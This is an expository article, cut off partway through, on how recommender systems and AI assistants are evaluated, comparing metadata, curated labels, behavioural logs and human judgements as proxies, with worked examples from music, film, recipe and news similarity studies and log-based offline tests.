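# Proxy criteria and human judgement in the evaluation of recommender systems and AI assistants

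## What a ranking is tested against

A recommender system is software that chooses a short list of items, such as videos, songs, products or news stories, for a particular user from a catalogue too large for anyone to look through. An AI assistant answers requests made in ordinary language, using a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue a piece of text. Developers of either kind of system end up with several versions. To find out which is best, they need a criterion, meaning whatever an evaluation uses to decide that one output is better than another. The same systems often rank in a different order depending on which criterion the developers choose.

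### From an output to an order of systems

Most published tests of recommenders involve no live users. Zangerle and Bauer call this offline evaluation in *Evaluating Recommender Systems*. The researcher starts with a stored table of ratings or purchases, with a row for each user and a column for each item. The researcher hides some entries, runs each algorithm to predict them, and scores the predictions. A common score is precision at ten, the share of the first ten recommended items that are relevant to the user. The researcher then averages each system's scores over users and ranks the systems by their averages.

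Tests of assistants follow the same steps with different material. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 LLM benchmarks and describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, for instance, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the stored one. Exact match appeared in 81.3% of the benchmarks, an LLM judge in 17.1%, and human ratings in 13.0% (a benchmark can use more than one).

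Some decisions that shape the final order come before any scoring. *Evaluation Perspectives of Recommender Systems* (Bauer, Said and Zangerle), the report of a 2024 seminar of 41 specialists, discusses how researchers turn star ratings into "relevant" or "not relevant". One method counts every rating of three stars or more as relevant, which assumes that three stars mean the same thing to everybody. Another uses each user's own average as the cut-off, but if a user only rates things she enjoyed, some of her favourites count as irrelevant.

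The labels from this step are called the evaluation's ground truth, but they are only assumed to be correct. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, used an LLM to label search results and counted every departure from trained assessors' labels as an error. They also noted that if machine and human labels agree 80% of the time, the remaining 20% could be errors by the machine, the humans or both.

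### Four families of criteria

Curated labels come from editors and other specialists, who give an item a category, a grade or a link to another item. In its account of how it recommends videos, YouTube says that evaluators follow published guidelines to assess how authoritative a channel or video is, with medical doctors helping on health topics. The stored answers of a mathematics benchmark serve a similar purpose. A curated label records whether an item meets a standard set beforehand. Specialists need time and training to produce these labels, so they rarely cover a whole catalogue. YouTube fits a model to its evaluators' decisions to extend them to the rest.

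Metadata are recorded facts about an item, such as its genre, author, date or tags. Publishers, uploaders and cataloguers enter them for their own purposes, so an evaluator can get them with almost no effort. They show only whether two items share a recorded property. An evaluator who counts a film as a good recommendation because it has the same genre as one the user liked relies on the idea behind content-based recommenders, which pick items with the same characteristics as the user's earlier favourites. Gaps in the data create a less obvious problem. Bauer and colleagues consider a catalogue in which only half the items have images. A researcher who drops the other half to make a comparison fair has changed the dataset, and some users may lose their entire history.

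Behavioural data are records of what users did, such as clicks, watch time, purchases, return visits and unsolicited ratings. Platforms log far more of these data than surveys could collect. The data show what users did with the items in front of them, but not necessarily what they want. Zangerle and Bauer rate inferences from clicks and purchases as less accurate than explicit ratings, and mostly one-sided. A purchase counts in an item's favour, but a listener who has never played a song may not know it exists. A system can also misread an action, for example by recording a skipped song when the listener has closed the app.

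Behavioural data are cheap to collect only for those who already run a platform. Testing a new version on live users takes a working system, an audience, and a company willing to risk some revenue, which is one reason academic researchers rely heavily on old logs. In *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) object that tests on these logs reward a model for finding what the user had already found. The model gets no credit for recommending a better item that the user never came across.

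For human judgements, the evaluator asks a person to rate an output or compare two. Each judgement concerns a particular list for a particular user, or a particular answer to a particular request, whereas a curated label belongs to an item and stays the same whoever receives it. A human judgement measures how good the output seems to the person asked. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) reports the cost of having people decide whether "they" in a text was singular or plural. Crowdworkers nominally cost $40.98 per 100 examples and local students $68.75, and 100 examples took one to two hours. The students were more accurate than the crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English. Judging a long answer to a medical question would presumably cost far more.

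Human judgements of a ranking depend on who makes them. A hired rater has to guess what the person who typed a search was looking for. Thomas and colleagues compared groups of labellers with feedback from real searchers on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The crowdworkers with the least training agreed with the searchers least, and trained, closely supervised raters did better. Raters also differ among themselves. Zangerle and Bauer list several drawbacks of user studies, including their expense, their small samples and people's tendency to behave differently when they know they are taking part in a study.

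### Target, proxy and construct validity

Evaluators use all of these criteria as stand-ins for a target, the quality they care about, which usually nobody can observe directly. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) treats the value of a recommendation to a user as an unobservable construct, much as social scientists treat quality of life or political ideology. A user may reply to a post because it made her angry, click on an item to find out what it is, or watch an addictive video out of temptation. On this view, engagement, the amount of interaction an item draws, is only evidence about value. The evaluator wants to know P(V = 1 | behaviours), the probability that the user values the item given everything she did with it.

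A proxy is a criterion that takes the place of the target and is easier to collect. A standard example is *click-through rate*, the share of displayed items that users click on. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019), a survey of real deployments, attributes its popularity partly to how easy it is to acquire, and notes many reports that it captures business value poorly. The same proxy can be tolerable for measuring business value and bad for measuring value to the user, or the reverse, so an evaluator has to name the target before judging the proxy.

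Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the quality it is meant to capture. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a scheme from political science that separates disputes about how a quality is defined from disputes about how it is measured. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how much text demeaning to social groups an assistant produces. She first needs an explicit definition, such as a list of linguistic patterns that includes equating a group with an animal. Then she needs an instrument, such as annotators who count the patterns in each output. A critic who objects that the list leaves out common slurs is disputing the definition, while one who objects that the annotators had too little training is disputing the instrument. Wallach and colleagues want to keep the two disputes separate so that people without technical training, including members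 of the groups concerned, can help debate the definition.

Abstract qualities have no universally agreed set of correct labels to check the result against. Evaluators have to argue for validity from indirect evidence, such as whether the scores predict anything outside the test. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers reviewed by Bean and colleagues offered evidence of construct validity. Of the reviewed papers that defined what they measured, nearly half used a contested definition.

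Validity differs from reliability, as *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) explains for LLM judges. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, even if it measures the wrong thing. For example, YouTube once chose related videos by the number of clicks they received. Click counts are highly repeatable, but people click on a thumbnail and a title before they have seen the video. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared the method to suggesting a television show because many people had flipped past it while changing channels, and announced a move towards using time watched.

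According to YouTube's later account, views fell by 20% at once. Many of the earlier clicks may have been wasted, but worse recommendations could also have caused the drop, and the account gives no separate measurement of value from that time. Watch time was also an imperfect measure, since people sometimes regret how they spent an evening. YouTube now also surveys viewers and counts time as "valued" only when the viewer gives the video four or five stars. High ratings are not enough for news and science, where the company does not want to recommend flat-earth videos even to viewers who report that they are very satisfied with them.

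### When the criterion is also the training goal

Developers also train assistants on preference data. Raters compare answers to the same request, and a separate program, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people prefer. The developers then train the assistant to write answers that score well on the reward model, so human judgement is a training goal as well as a measure. Similarly, YouTube's recommender system uses a model trained on survey answers to predict how viewers who skipped the survey would have rated a video, and YouTube holds some answers back to check the predictions. At Bing, Thomas and colleagues retrained parts of the search engine on labels from their LLM and report about six months' worth of improvement in a single step. They also warn that a system can over-fit to the quirks of the labelling model without returning more relevant results, though they saw no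 sign of this in their own data. If this happens, the score on that criterion will keep rising, so the evaluator needs a different criterion to detect the problem.

### How far two criteria agree

An evaluator can compare a cheap criterion with a more expensive one at two levels. Label-level agreement is how often the two give the same verdict on a single output. Researchers often report it as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for as much agreement as chance alone would produce. System-level agreement is how closely the two put whole systems in the same order. The usual statistic for it is Kendall's tau:

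tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

A pair of systems is concordant if the same system ranks higher on both criteria, and discordant if a different system ranks higher on each. Tau is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

Take an invented example with four systems, A, B, C and D, which make six pairs.

| Criterion | Order, best first | Pairs in reverse of the human order | Tau with the human order |
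|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | A, B, C, D | none | 1 |
| Metadata | A, C, B, D | B and C | (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67 |
| Clicks | C, A, B, D | A and C, B and C | (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33 |

Two sets of relevance labels can rank systems similarly without agreeing closely on individual documents. *Judging the Judges* (2025) compares many sets of LLM-generated relevance labels with human ones and finds that agreement on labels (kappa) varies a good deal from set to set, while agreement on system rankings (tau) hardly changes. In *NormasTCU* (2026), a test of fifteen search systems on Brazilian Portuguese documents, the LLM labels differed from the reference labels on individual documents, yet the two sets of labels ranked the systems similarly by precision at ten, with a tau of 0.79 to 0.87. Fifteen systems make 105 pairs, so, ignoring ties, the two rankings ordered roughly seven to eleven pairs differently.

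Errors in single labels can average out. A judge who overrates every system equally raises all the scores without changing the order. Errors that favour one kind of system do not average out, even with more labels from the same source. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found a case of this among high-performing search systems, where LLM judges completely inverted the human order and placed every LLM-based system above reference systems that human judges had ranked higher. The choice of human labels can also change a ranking. In *NormasTCU*, the third-place system fell to ninth when one annotator's labels were used.

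The minimum tau for accepting a substitute is partly a matter of convention. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) suggests at least 0.9 for replacing human labels with an LLM's. A ranking of fifteen systems can have up to five reversed pairs and still meet that threshold, but with four systems a single reversal lowers tau to 0.67. Both metadata and clicks fall below 0.9 in the invented example.

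Their failures have different consequences, however. By metadata, A is still the best system, and swapping B and C does not matter to a developer who will release only the winner. Swapping A and B instead would also have given a tau of 0.67, but it would have changed the winner. Thomas and colleagues avoid this problem by using a statistic that gives more weight to the top of the list, reasoning that an experimenter might look seriously at only the top three or four systems.

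No such statistic can show which of two orders is right. Tau between clicks and human judges is 0.33 whichever the evaluator takes as ground truth. The developer in the example would release A based on the human judgements and C based on the clicks, and so needs some other basis for choosing between the two orders.

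## Metadata and curated labels tested against perceived similarity

Many websites show related items beside the one a user is viewing, such as similar artists on a band's page or "more like this" under a film. The recommender chooses them with a similarity function, which takes two items and returns a number for how alike they are. A developer can build the function from an editor's lists, from genres and dates, or from records of which items the same people own. She can also ask people how alike two items seem. Because everyone who opens the page can get the same list, raters do not have to guess at a stranger's tastes. Related-item lists are therefore a good case for comparing labels, metadata, behaviour and human judgement directly.

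Raters' answers about similarity come close to measuring the developer's target if she wants items that users will recognise as similar, but they are only another proxy if she wants items that users will go on to watch or cook.

### Editors, collections and web text

In *The Quest for Ground Truth in Musical Artist Similarity*, Ellis, Whitman and colleagues (2002) wanted a similarity score for every pair among 412 artists so that they could train software to estimate similarity from recordings alone. They chose the artists most popular on a file-sharing network in August 2001, mostly pop and rock acts, and built scores from three kinds of evidence.

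Their curated labels came from the All Music Guide, whose professional editors list similar artists for many of the artists they describe. The lists averaged only 5.4 of the 412 artists, so the researchers extended them by counting the steps between artists. Artists with a direct link are at distance 1, and those with no direct link but a neighbour in common are at distance 2. The furthest pair, Miles Davis and the country singer Wade Hayes, were 13 steps apart.

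The behavioural data came from the folders that users shared on OpenNap, a music-sharing service. After cleaning, these gave about 400,000 records of a user having a particular song. Write C(a) for the number of collections that include artist a, C(a, b) for the number that include both a and b, and c for the most popular artist of all. If a is more popular than b, their similarity is:

S(a, b) = C(a, b) / C(b) × (1 − |C(a) − C(b)| / C(c))

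The first factor is the share of b's owners who also have a. A star like Madonna would score highly with almost every artist on that factor alone, so the second factor lowers the score when one artist is much more popular than the other. Suppose 100 people have b, 60 of them also have a, 300 people have a in total, and the top artist is in 1,000 collections. The score is then 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

For the third kind of evidence, the researchers searched the web for each artist's name and compared the words on the resulting pages. They tested single words, word pairs, noun phrases and adjectives separately.

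The human similarity judgements came from more than 1,100 people who took a survey or played a game on a website. In the survey, respondents saw one artist and picked the most similar from about ten others. In the game, players moved from one artist to a distant one through a chain of similar artists, choosing at each step the name closest to the destination. The survey produced about 6,200 answers and the game about 7,400. The survey also included invented band names, such as "Blonde and Bipolar", to catch careless respondents.

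The researchers scored each measure by using it to sort the list that the respondent had seen and noting where the respondent's choice came. They rescaled this position to run from 1 to 10 and averaged it over all answers. A perfect measure would score 1 and a random one about 5.5. The researchers ignored differences smaller than 0.1.

| Measure | Survey, all artists | Survey, known artists only | Game, all artists | Game, known artists only |
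|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editors and collections combined | 3.52 | 4.26 | 4.41 | 5.02 |
| Editors' guide | 3.83 | 4.07 | 4.50 | 4.87 |
| Users' collections | 4.06 | 5.14 | 4.65 | 5.35 |
| Web text, word pairs | 4.55 | 4.46 | 5.37 | 5.36 |
| Web text, noun phrases | 5.20 | 4.66 | 5.39 | 5.35 |
| Random order | 5.42 | 5.44 | 5.49 | 5.45 |

On the full survey, a simple average of the editors' and collections measures came closest to the respondents' choices. Ellis and colleagues thought this made sense because the average combines two bodies of knowledge.

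The result changes when the scoring accounts for respondents' familiarity with the artists. Someone who passes over an unknown name has not judged that artist to be dissimilar. The researchers therefore repeated the scoring using only artists the respondent had chosen at some point on the site, which cut the average survey list from about nine names to 3.6. The editors' measure alone then did best, scoring 4.07 against 4.26 for the combination. The collections measure worsened to 5.14, behind every version of the web text. The editors' measure also overtook the combination in the game. It agreed with respondents in 58.5% of comparisons between two known artists, while the collections measure agreed in 50.6%, the same as the random order.

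Ellis and colleagues suggest that ranks worsen after the filter because the unknown artists were mostly the dissimilar ones at the bottom of the list. But that should affect all the measures, yet the editors' score worsened by only 0.24 while the collections score worsened by 1.08. Popularity may explain the gap. The survey began with the most popular artists, and for a popular artist the second factor in the formula pushes other popular artists up the list. Respondents could only sensibly pick names they recognised, so the collections measure may have partly predicted fame. In *Item familiarity as a possible confounding factor in user-centric recommender systems evaluation*, Jannach, Lerche and Jugovac (2015) raise the same concern about user studies in general, since the effort of judging a recommendation can depend on whether the person already knows the item.

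The survey has a more serious flaw. Ellis and colleagues collected fresh judgements to avoid testing a measure on its own data, but they drew the ten options from the nearest artists on three of the measures under test: the editors' guide, the collections and the noun phrases. Listeners could not choose an artist missing from all three, even if most would have named that artist first, so the ranks compare the measures only on artists that these three supplied. The game has a similar problem, since its options came mainly from the editors' own links.

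The respondents did not all agree with one another either, though a single ordering fitted to their answers afterwards could match 88.2% of them. The team's follow-up, *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Acoustic and Subjective Music-Similarity Measures* (2004), abandons the search for a single ground truth for a "consensus truth", and measures which source of opinion agrees best on average with the others. This is a practical way to pick a reference, but sources that share a bias, for instance towards famous artists, will also agree with each other.

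### Learning a similarity function from judgements

Research on films gave clearer evidence against using behavioural data to measure similarity. In *Judging Similarity*, Yao and Harper (2018) built six similarity functions and tested them with more than 22,000 user evaluations. They also surveyed over 700 people about what they expect from recommendations of similar films. Some functions compared the films' content, while others used ratings or clickstreams, the records of what visitors click on a site. The content-based functions better matched users' expectations for both similarity and recommendation quality. A function based on ratings treats two films as similar when the same people rate them alike, but people often enjoy films that have little in common.

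Trattner and Jannach, in *Learning to Recommend Similar Items from Human Judgements*, used people's similarity judgements to work out how much weight each piece of information about an item should get. They began with main dishes from Allrecipes, a large recipe website, and computed 17 similarity scores for each pair of recipes from the title, photograph, ingredients and cooking directions. For films they computed 20 scores, which also drew on genre, plot, director, stars, release date, and users' tags and ratings.

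Crowdworkers then rated pairs on a scale from 1 (completely different) to 5 (more or less the same). One of each worker's ten pairs contained an instruction to give the highest rating regardless of opinion. In the recipe study only 171 of 381 workers followed it, which left 1,539 usable judgements; the film study ended with 1,395. Careless answers made the metadata look worse than they were. The best single recipe score correlated with the judgements at 0.44 when everyone counted and at 0.56 among the attentive workers. (These are Spearman correlations, which are 1 when two orders match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated.)

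The learned function is a weighted sum of the separate scores:

similarity(i, j) = β₁ s₁(i, j) + β₂ s₂(i, j) + … + βₖ sₖ(i, j)

Each s is one score, such as the overlap between two ingredient lists, and each β is a weight. The researchers chose the weights whose predictions came closest to the workers' ratings and tested them on pairs not used in the fitting. The version that worked best, ridge regression, also penalises large weights, which helps when many scores carry the same information.

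For recipes, the text of the ingredient list was the strongest single predictor of perceived similarity, with a correlation of 0.56, followed by the directions at 0.54. The colourfulness of the photograph correlated at only 0.09. For films, genre was the strongest predictor at 0.56, followed by tags at 0.49, while having the same director correlated at only 0.10. Combining all the predictors raised the correlation to 0.66 for recipes and 0.60 for films. Genre alone therefore predicts perceived similarity between films nearly as well as all the predictors combined, and a developer can use it before a system has any users.

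That figure for genre, however, depends on how similarity is calculated. It comes from the Jaccard index, which divides the number of genres two films share by the total number of different genres they have between them. A romantic comedy and a crime comedy share one genre out of three, so they score 0.33. When Trattner and Jannach compared the same genre fields with a topic model, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together, the correlation fell to 0.13. An evaluator who reports only that she measured similarity "by genre" therefore omits the calculation, which determines whether the measure works.

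What workers said they relied on was a poor guide to what predicted their ratings. The recipe workers said they relied most on the title and the picture and least on the directions, yet the directions predicted their ratings better than the picture did. The film workers reported paying little attention to release dates, which nonetheless correlated with their ratings at 0.37. They may have been mistaken, or the dates may have reflected another feature such as genre, since films of similar genre also tended to have similar dates in this sample. The sampling probably strengthened such overlaps, because the researchers took a third of the pairs from the most similar in the catalogue, by the average of all the scores, and a third from the least similar. In these pairs, most scores will be high together or low together, so all the correlations may be higher than they would be for pairs drawn at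 random.

Trattner and Jannach then tested the learned functions on new people, which they say earlier work often failed to do. 349 people judged recipe lists and 837 judged film lists. Each person saw five reference items with five recommendations for each, all chosen by the same method. For recipes, people found the lists most similar when they came from the combined function or the functions based on titles, ingredients or directions. The image-based function scored much lower, and random choices scored lowest. For films, the combined functions, the tags and a ratings-based method scored highest, with no significant difference between them.

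The film result fits poorly with Yao and Harper's, since a method based only on ratings did as well as any other. Recipe titles also did better than expected from the pairwise ratings. Trattner and Jannach suggest that several similar titles in one list may influence people in a way that a single pair does not. Both results are reasons to test a similarity function on the kind of list that users will see.

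### The same functions applied to news

Starke, Larsen and Trattner (2021), in *Predicting Feature-based Similarity in the News Domain Using Human Judgments*, repeated the exercise with 2,400 political articles from the *Washington Post*. The 241 of 401 participants who passed the attention check gave 2,169 judgements. The table shows the highest correlation any function reached for each kind of information, with Trattner and Jannach's results for comparison.

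| Information compared | Recipes | Films | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category (genre or news subcategory) | not used | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Main text (directions, plot or article) | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Title | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Image | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Date | not used | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Director or author | not used | 0.10 | 0.13 |

Participants said that they relied heavily on headlines, but their judgements were almost unrelated to the scores from functions that compared headlines. These functions mostly count matching letters or words, and two headlines about the same vote may have no words in common, while two recipes for chicken soup are likely to share words in their titles. Subcategory was hardly better as a predictor, because all the articles were about politics and two articles from the same part of the politics section can cover different stories.

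Starke and colleagues also trained a model on all the scores together and judged it about as accurate as the film model, with an R² of 0.33 for news and 0.36 for films. R² is the share of the variation in people's ratings that a model explains. Their error figures imply a much bigger gap. For news, the root mean square error was 0.965 from guessing the average rating every time and 0.910 with the model, which gives an R² of 1 − (0.910 / 0.965)², or 0.11. The same calculation gives 0.36 for films and 0.50 for recipes, in line with the published values. Since 0.33 is the square root of 0.11, the news figure is probably a correlation coefficient mislabelled as R². If so, the model explains about a tenth of the variation in news ratings, less than a third of the share explained for films.

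The test itself may partly explain the weak correlations. The articles were several years old, and participants gave higher similarity ratings to articles they were familiar with. But when the researchers kept only the familiar pairs, the correlation for the full text rose only from 0.29 to 0.33. Participants also saw most pairs as quite dissimilar, which left less variation to predict. Starke and colleagues suggest trying functions designed for news, such as ones that compare the people and places mentioned in each article.

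### Whether the most similar item is the most useful

A function that matches perceived similarity may still make poor recommendations, because people don't always want similar items. Someone who has just finished an article seldom wants to read it again in different words, but a cook with a fridge full of ingredients may want a recipe very close to the one on the screen.

Yao and Harper asked participants how similar the two films in each pair were and how far they would recommend the second to someone who liked the first. Trattner and Jannach summarise the results as showing that similarity and relevance could conflict. Their own follow-up studies found no such conflict. People found the recipes and films chosen by the combined function similar, and also said they were likely to try them. For recipes, the combined, title and ingredient functions all beat random choices on how likely people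 were to try them. For films, the combined functions, the tags and the ratings-based method did best, and the ratings-based method scored highest on willingness to watch. The same kind of method had given only mediocre results in Yao and Harper's study.

Trattner and Jannach attribute the difference to the setting. Their participants judged each item as part of a list, while Yao and Harper's judged isolated pairs. The questions also differed. Recommending a film to someone else who liked *Alien* means judging how well the two films go together, but saying "I would watch this" also depends on whether the film looks good. A ratings-based method tends to find films that the same people enjoy, so it could do well on the question about watching without doing well on the one about recommending.

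The two findings may also be compatible. Trattner and Jannach compared whole methods, some of which produced lists with little resemblance to the reference item. Recommendations can become more useful as lists go from random to similar, even if they become less useful once the items are nearly identical. There is slight evidence of this drawback in their data, since people found the most similar lists the least diverse and the least surprising. They also measured only what people said they would do, not what they went on to cook or watch.

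An earlier film study by Wang and colleagues (2017), with 79 participants, supports the use of behavioural data. It compared two content-based recommenders with collaborative filtering, which predicts what a user will like from the ratings of people with similar tastes. According to Trattner and Jannach's account, participants preferred the content-based recommender whose weights came from human similarity judgements to the one without them, but they liked collaborative filtering best. This suggests that similarity to past favourites is not the best guide to what someone will enjoy. However, the recommendations were based on each user's long-term tastes, so the study doesn't show which films should be recommended alongside a particular film.

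*A Field Study of Related Video Recommendations* (Zhong, Menezes and colleagues, 2018) compared several ways of choosing related film trailers in a live test. The methods based on recency and on similarity drew the most clicks per display, and the recency method led to the most engagement with the trailers themselves. Release dates, which are easily obtained metadata, thus worked at least as well as a measure of similarity. Clicks are imperfect evidence of value, but the study shows that a recommender can attract interest without offering the closest match.

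Whether greater similarity makes recommendations more useful seems to depend on what the user came for and how close the recommended items already are. The evidence does not support a general trade-off between similarity and usefulness, or a general tendency for them to rise together. A developer who cares about usefulness needs to ask the people who will get the list about it, separately from similarity.

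### Critics' co-mentions as a measure of similarity

Badillo-Goicoechea and He (2026) return to expert opinion with far more data than Ellis and colleagues had. In *Recovering Expert Critic-Sourced Adjacency between Musical Artists from Acoustic Distributions*, they link two artists whenever a critic mentions one in a review of the other. Their network covers 19,059 artists and draws on about 61,000 album reviews from ten outlets, including Pitchfork and the *Guardian*. They present these links as one possible measure of similarity and ask how far it reflects the artists' sound. A critic might mention Brian Eno in a review of David Bowie's *Low* because the two sound alike, or because Eno worked on the record.

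The researchers described each artist by 80 acoustic properties of their recordings, such as timbre and rhythm. For each property, they compared the spread of values across the two artists' tracks, since two artists can have the same average sound while one varies much more. A model then used the 80 differences to predict which pairs the critics had linked, and was tested only on artists absent from its training data. They report the AUC, the probability that the model scores a random linked pair above a random unlinked pair, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.767 for all links, 0.788 for pairs with at least two mentions, 0.815 for at least three and 0.865 for at least five.

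Badillo-Goicoechea and He conclude that critics who agree are detecting something real in the sound, and that single mentions reflect more of the social side of music, such as shared scenes, personas and places in the canon. The first claim is plausible but not established, because their count adds up mentions, so one reviewer who names the same predecessor in five reviews counts as much as five critics who agree. Fame is a less likely explanation for the rise, since the AUC barely changed between rarely and frequently mentioned artists (0.718 to 0.733).

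There is less evidence for the social interpretation of the single mentions. A link that the model fails to predict may reflect a shared scene, a musical resemblance that the 80 properties do not capture, or a passing remark. The study achieved its purpose of showing that critics' links have some basis in sound, but it did not survey listeners, so a developer who wants artists that listeners find similar would still have to ask them. Ellis and colleagues' survey is a closer precedent for doing so, despite its flawed list of options.

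### When a label can stand in for a judgement

Researchers often use metadata this way without any check. A common example is intra-list similarity, a score for how varied a list of recommendations is. It is the average similarity of all the pairs in the list:

ILS = (sum of sim(i, j) over all pairs) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

Intra-list similarity is the average similarity between all pairs of items in a list, so a lower value means a more diverse list. The formula doesn't specify how to measure similarity, and Jesse, Bauer and Jannach observe in *Intra-List Similarity and Human Diversity Perceptions of Recommendations* that researchers may choose a measure simply because the metadata are available. In user studies with more than 500 participants, they found a measure for films and a measure for recipes that tracked people's sense of diversity well. Other measures did not, and a measure that worked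 in one domain did not necessarily work in the other. If a measure hasn't been checked against users' perceptions, an algorithm that increases diversity on it may only be spreading its recommendations over more genre codes, without users noticing any difference.

People's inconsistency cannot fully explain such mismatches. Jesse and colleagues describe a study by Colucci and colleagues (2016) in which participants said whether pairs of films were similar. Participants agreed unanimously on 62% of the pairs. But of the pairs that the best of three similarity functions picked out as similar, people considered only 55% similar.

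A label can reasonably replace a judgement if someone has compared the two on the same kind of item, with the same formula, and with a question that matches the target. Genre overlap meets this test for the perceived similarity of films, at least as a rough first measure. It has not met the test for whether people want to watch the films, and the nearest equivalent in news fails even for similarity. The items compared also have to be chosen without using the label, or the comparison will repeat the mistake in Ellis and colleagues' survey.

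Unless labels are compared with listeners' judgements of similarity, a high score shows only that the system reproduces the cataloguer's scheme. Ellis and colleagues describe musical genres as categories led by the record industry's marketing. Software that sorts songs into them accurately has learned those marketing categories, which may not match how listeners hear the music. Schemes also differ between catalogues. Badillo-Goicoechea and He cite research in which genre classifiers trained on one collection did poorly on others that used the same genre names, because annotators applied labels such as "Rock" inconsistently. If the goal is to reproduce a particular scheme, as when a shop wants new stock filed under its existing headings, the labels don't need to be checked against human judgement.

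The comparison can be inexpensive. Trattner and Jannach offered each crowdworker 50 cents to judge ten pairs, so their 400 recipe workers would have cost at most about $200 before the platform's fees. They learned which parts of a recipe a similarity function should use. The photograph was the least informative of the four parts, although the workers believed they relied on it.

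## Logged interactions tested against commissioned relevance judgements

Whether a film is a good recommendation, unlike how similar it is to another film, depends on the viewer, so an evaluator has to ask the viewer or look at their past behaviour. Most researchers use past behaviour, because stored ratings cost almost nothing to reuse. A few have paid people to judge the recommendations instead, and some systems rank very differently under those judgements.

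### How a log-based test counts hits

Cañamares, Castells and Moffat describe the usual offline test in *Offline Evaluation Options for Recommender Systems*. The researcher hides some of the ratings, often a random fifth, and trains the recommender on the rest (the training data). For each user, the recommender scores every film that she has not rated in the training data and lists the films with the highest scores. A listed film is a hit if the user's hidden rating of it is high.

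Most recommended films have no rating in the hidden test data. In MovieLens 1M, a widely used set of a million film ratings, only 4.47% of the possible pairs of user and film have a rating. *Agreement and Disagreement between True and False-Positive Metrics in Recommender Systems Evaluation* (Mena-Maldonado, Cañamares and colleagues, 2020) tested a range of recommenders on these data and found that, on average, 83.16% of the films in their top tens were unrated. Researchers usually count such films as misses.

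Suppose a user has rated five films highly and the researcher hides her rating of *Titanic*. One system recommends *Titanic* and nine films she would dislike, and gets one hit. Another recommends ten films she has never heard of but would love, and gets no hits.

The same rule favours popular films. In the invented example below, a service has 1,000 users. The researcher hides a fifth of each film's ratings, then recommends each film to every user who has no training rating for it.

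| | Popular film | Obscure film |
|---|---|---|
| Users who have rated it | 500 | 50 |
| Share of those users who liked it | 40% | 60% |
| Hidden ratings | 100 | 10 |
| Hidden ratings that are likes | 40 | 6 |
| Users who get the recommendation | 600 | 960 |
| Hits per 100 recommendations | 6.7 | 0.6 |
| Known dislikes per 100 recommendations | 10 | 0.4 |

If the people who rated each film are typical, the obscure film is the better recommendation, since 60% of users would like it and only 40% would like the popular one. Yet the popular film scores more than ten times as high, because far more users have a hidden rating for it.

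Mena-Maldonado and colleagues give the general rule, which builds on a 2018 proof by Cañamares and Castells. With a random split, the order of items that gets the most hits in first place ranks each item i by:

p(liked | rated, i) × p(rated | i) / (1 − p(rated | i))

Here "rated" means rated in the training data. The first factor is the share of raters who liked the item, and the rest of the product grows with the number of raters. The popular film gets 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.27, and the obscure one gets 0.6 × 0.04 / 0.96 = 0.025.

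*Exposure bias* is the error that arises because a log holds responses only to items that users came across, whether through the recommender in use at the time or otherwise. In an evaluation, *popularity bias* is the credit an item gets for having many ratings rather than for being liked. Data are *missing not at random* when the chance that a rating is absent depends on the item or on what the user would think of it. Random gaps would make scores less reliable but would not favour popular items.

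The last row of the table shows that the popular film also has more known dislikes per recommendation, so it looks both better and worse than the obscure film. Mena-Maldonado and colleagues found this pattern in real data from MovieLens 1M, where the systems with the most hits also tended to recommend the most films that users had disliked. The contradiction disappeared when the researchers removed unrated films from the lists. Doing so would also put the two films in the invented example in the right order. But a real service has to rank unrated films too, and if a log records only positive actions, such as purchases, removing the unrated items would give every system the same score.

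Researchers can correct some other faults in log-based tests. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (Hidasi and Czapp, 2023) criticises random splits for letting a system learn from events that happened after the ones it has to predict. Splitting the log by date avoids this. The paper also criticises ranking the hidden item against a small random sample of other items to save computing time. An item that a system ranks 1,490th out of 10,000 still has a better than 90% chance of reaching the top 20 when it is ranked against only 100 random items.

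Hidasi and Czapp defend log-based testing because outsiders cannot check experiments on a company's live users, and because a system's ability to predict behaviour correlates loosely with its performance in live use. They accept that a perfect predictor would recommend only what people would have found on their own, and that small differences in score do not predict differences in live performance. Their defence supports using logs to discard weak systems, but gives little reason to think logs can be used to identify a system that is unusually good at finding unfamiliar items.

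### A simulated perfect recommender

Researchers cannot measure the size of the error from real logs, because they don't know what users would have thought of the missing items. Tian and Ekstrand (2020), in *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results*, therefore simulated users and generated the full set of items each would like. They drew each user's consumed items from that set, either at random or with popular items more likely to appear. They then hid a fifth of the consumed items and ran a conventional test.

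One recommender, the Oracle, had access to the users' true tastes and listed only items they would like. Another, Popular, recommended the most widely consumed items to everyone. The researchers tuned the simulations to resemble three real datasets, covering films, digital music and video games, and ran each version 100 times. The table shows how often the Oracle won in three of the versions where users were more likely to consume popular items.

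| Simulated data | Precision | Recall | Reciprocal rank | nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games, unrelated tastes | 100% | 5% | 0% | 85% |
| Films, unrelated tastes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Films, related tastes | 100% | 100% | 89% | 100% |

Recall is the share of the hidden items that appear in the list. Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first hit, and nDCG gives more credit for hits near the top. "Unrelated tastes" means that knowing a user likes one item does not help predict whether they will like another.

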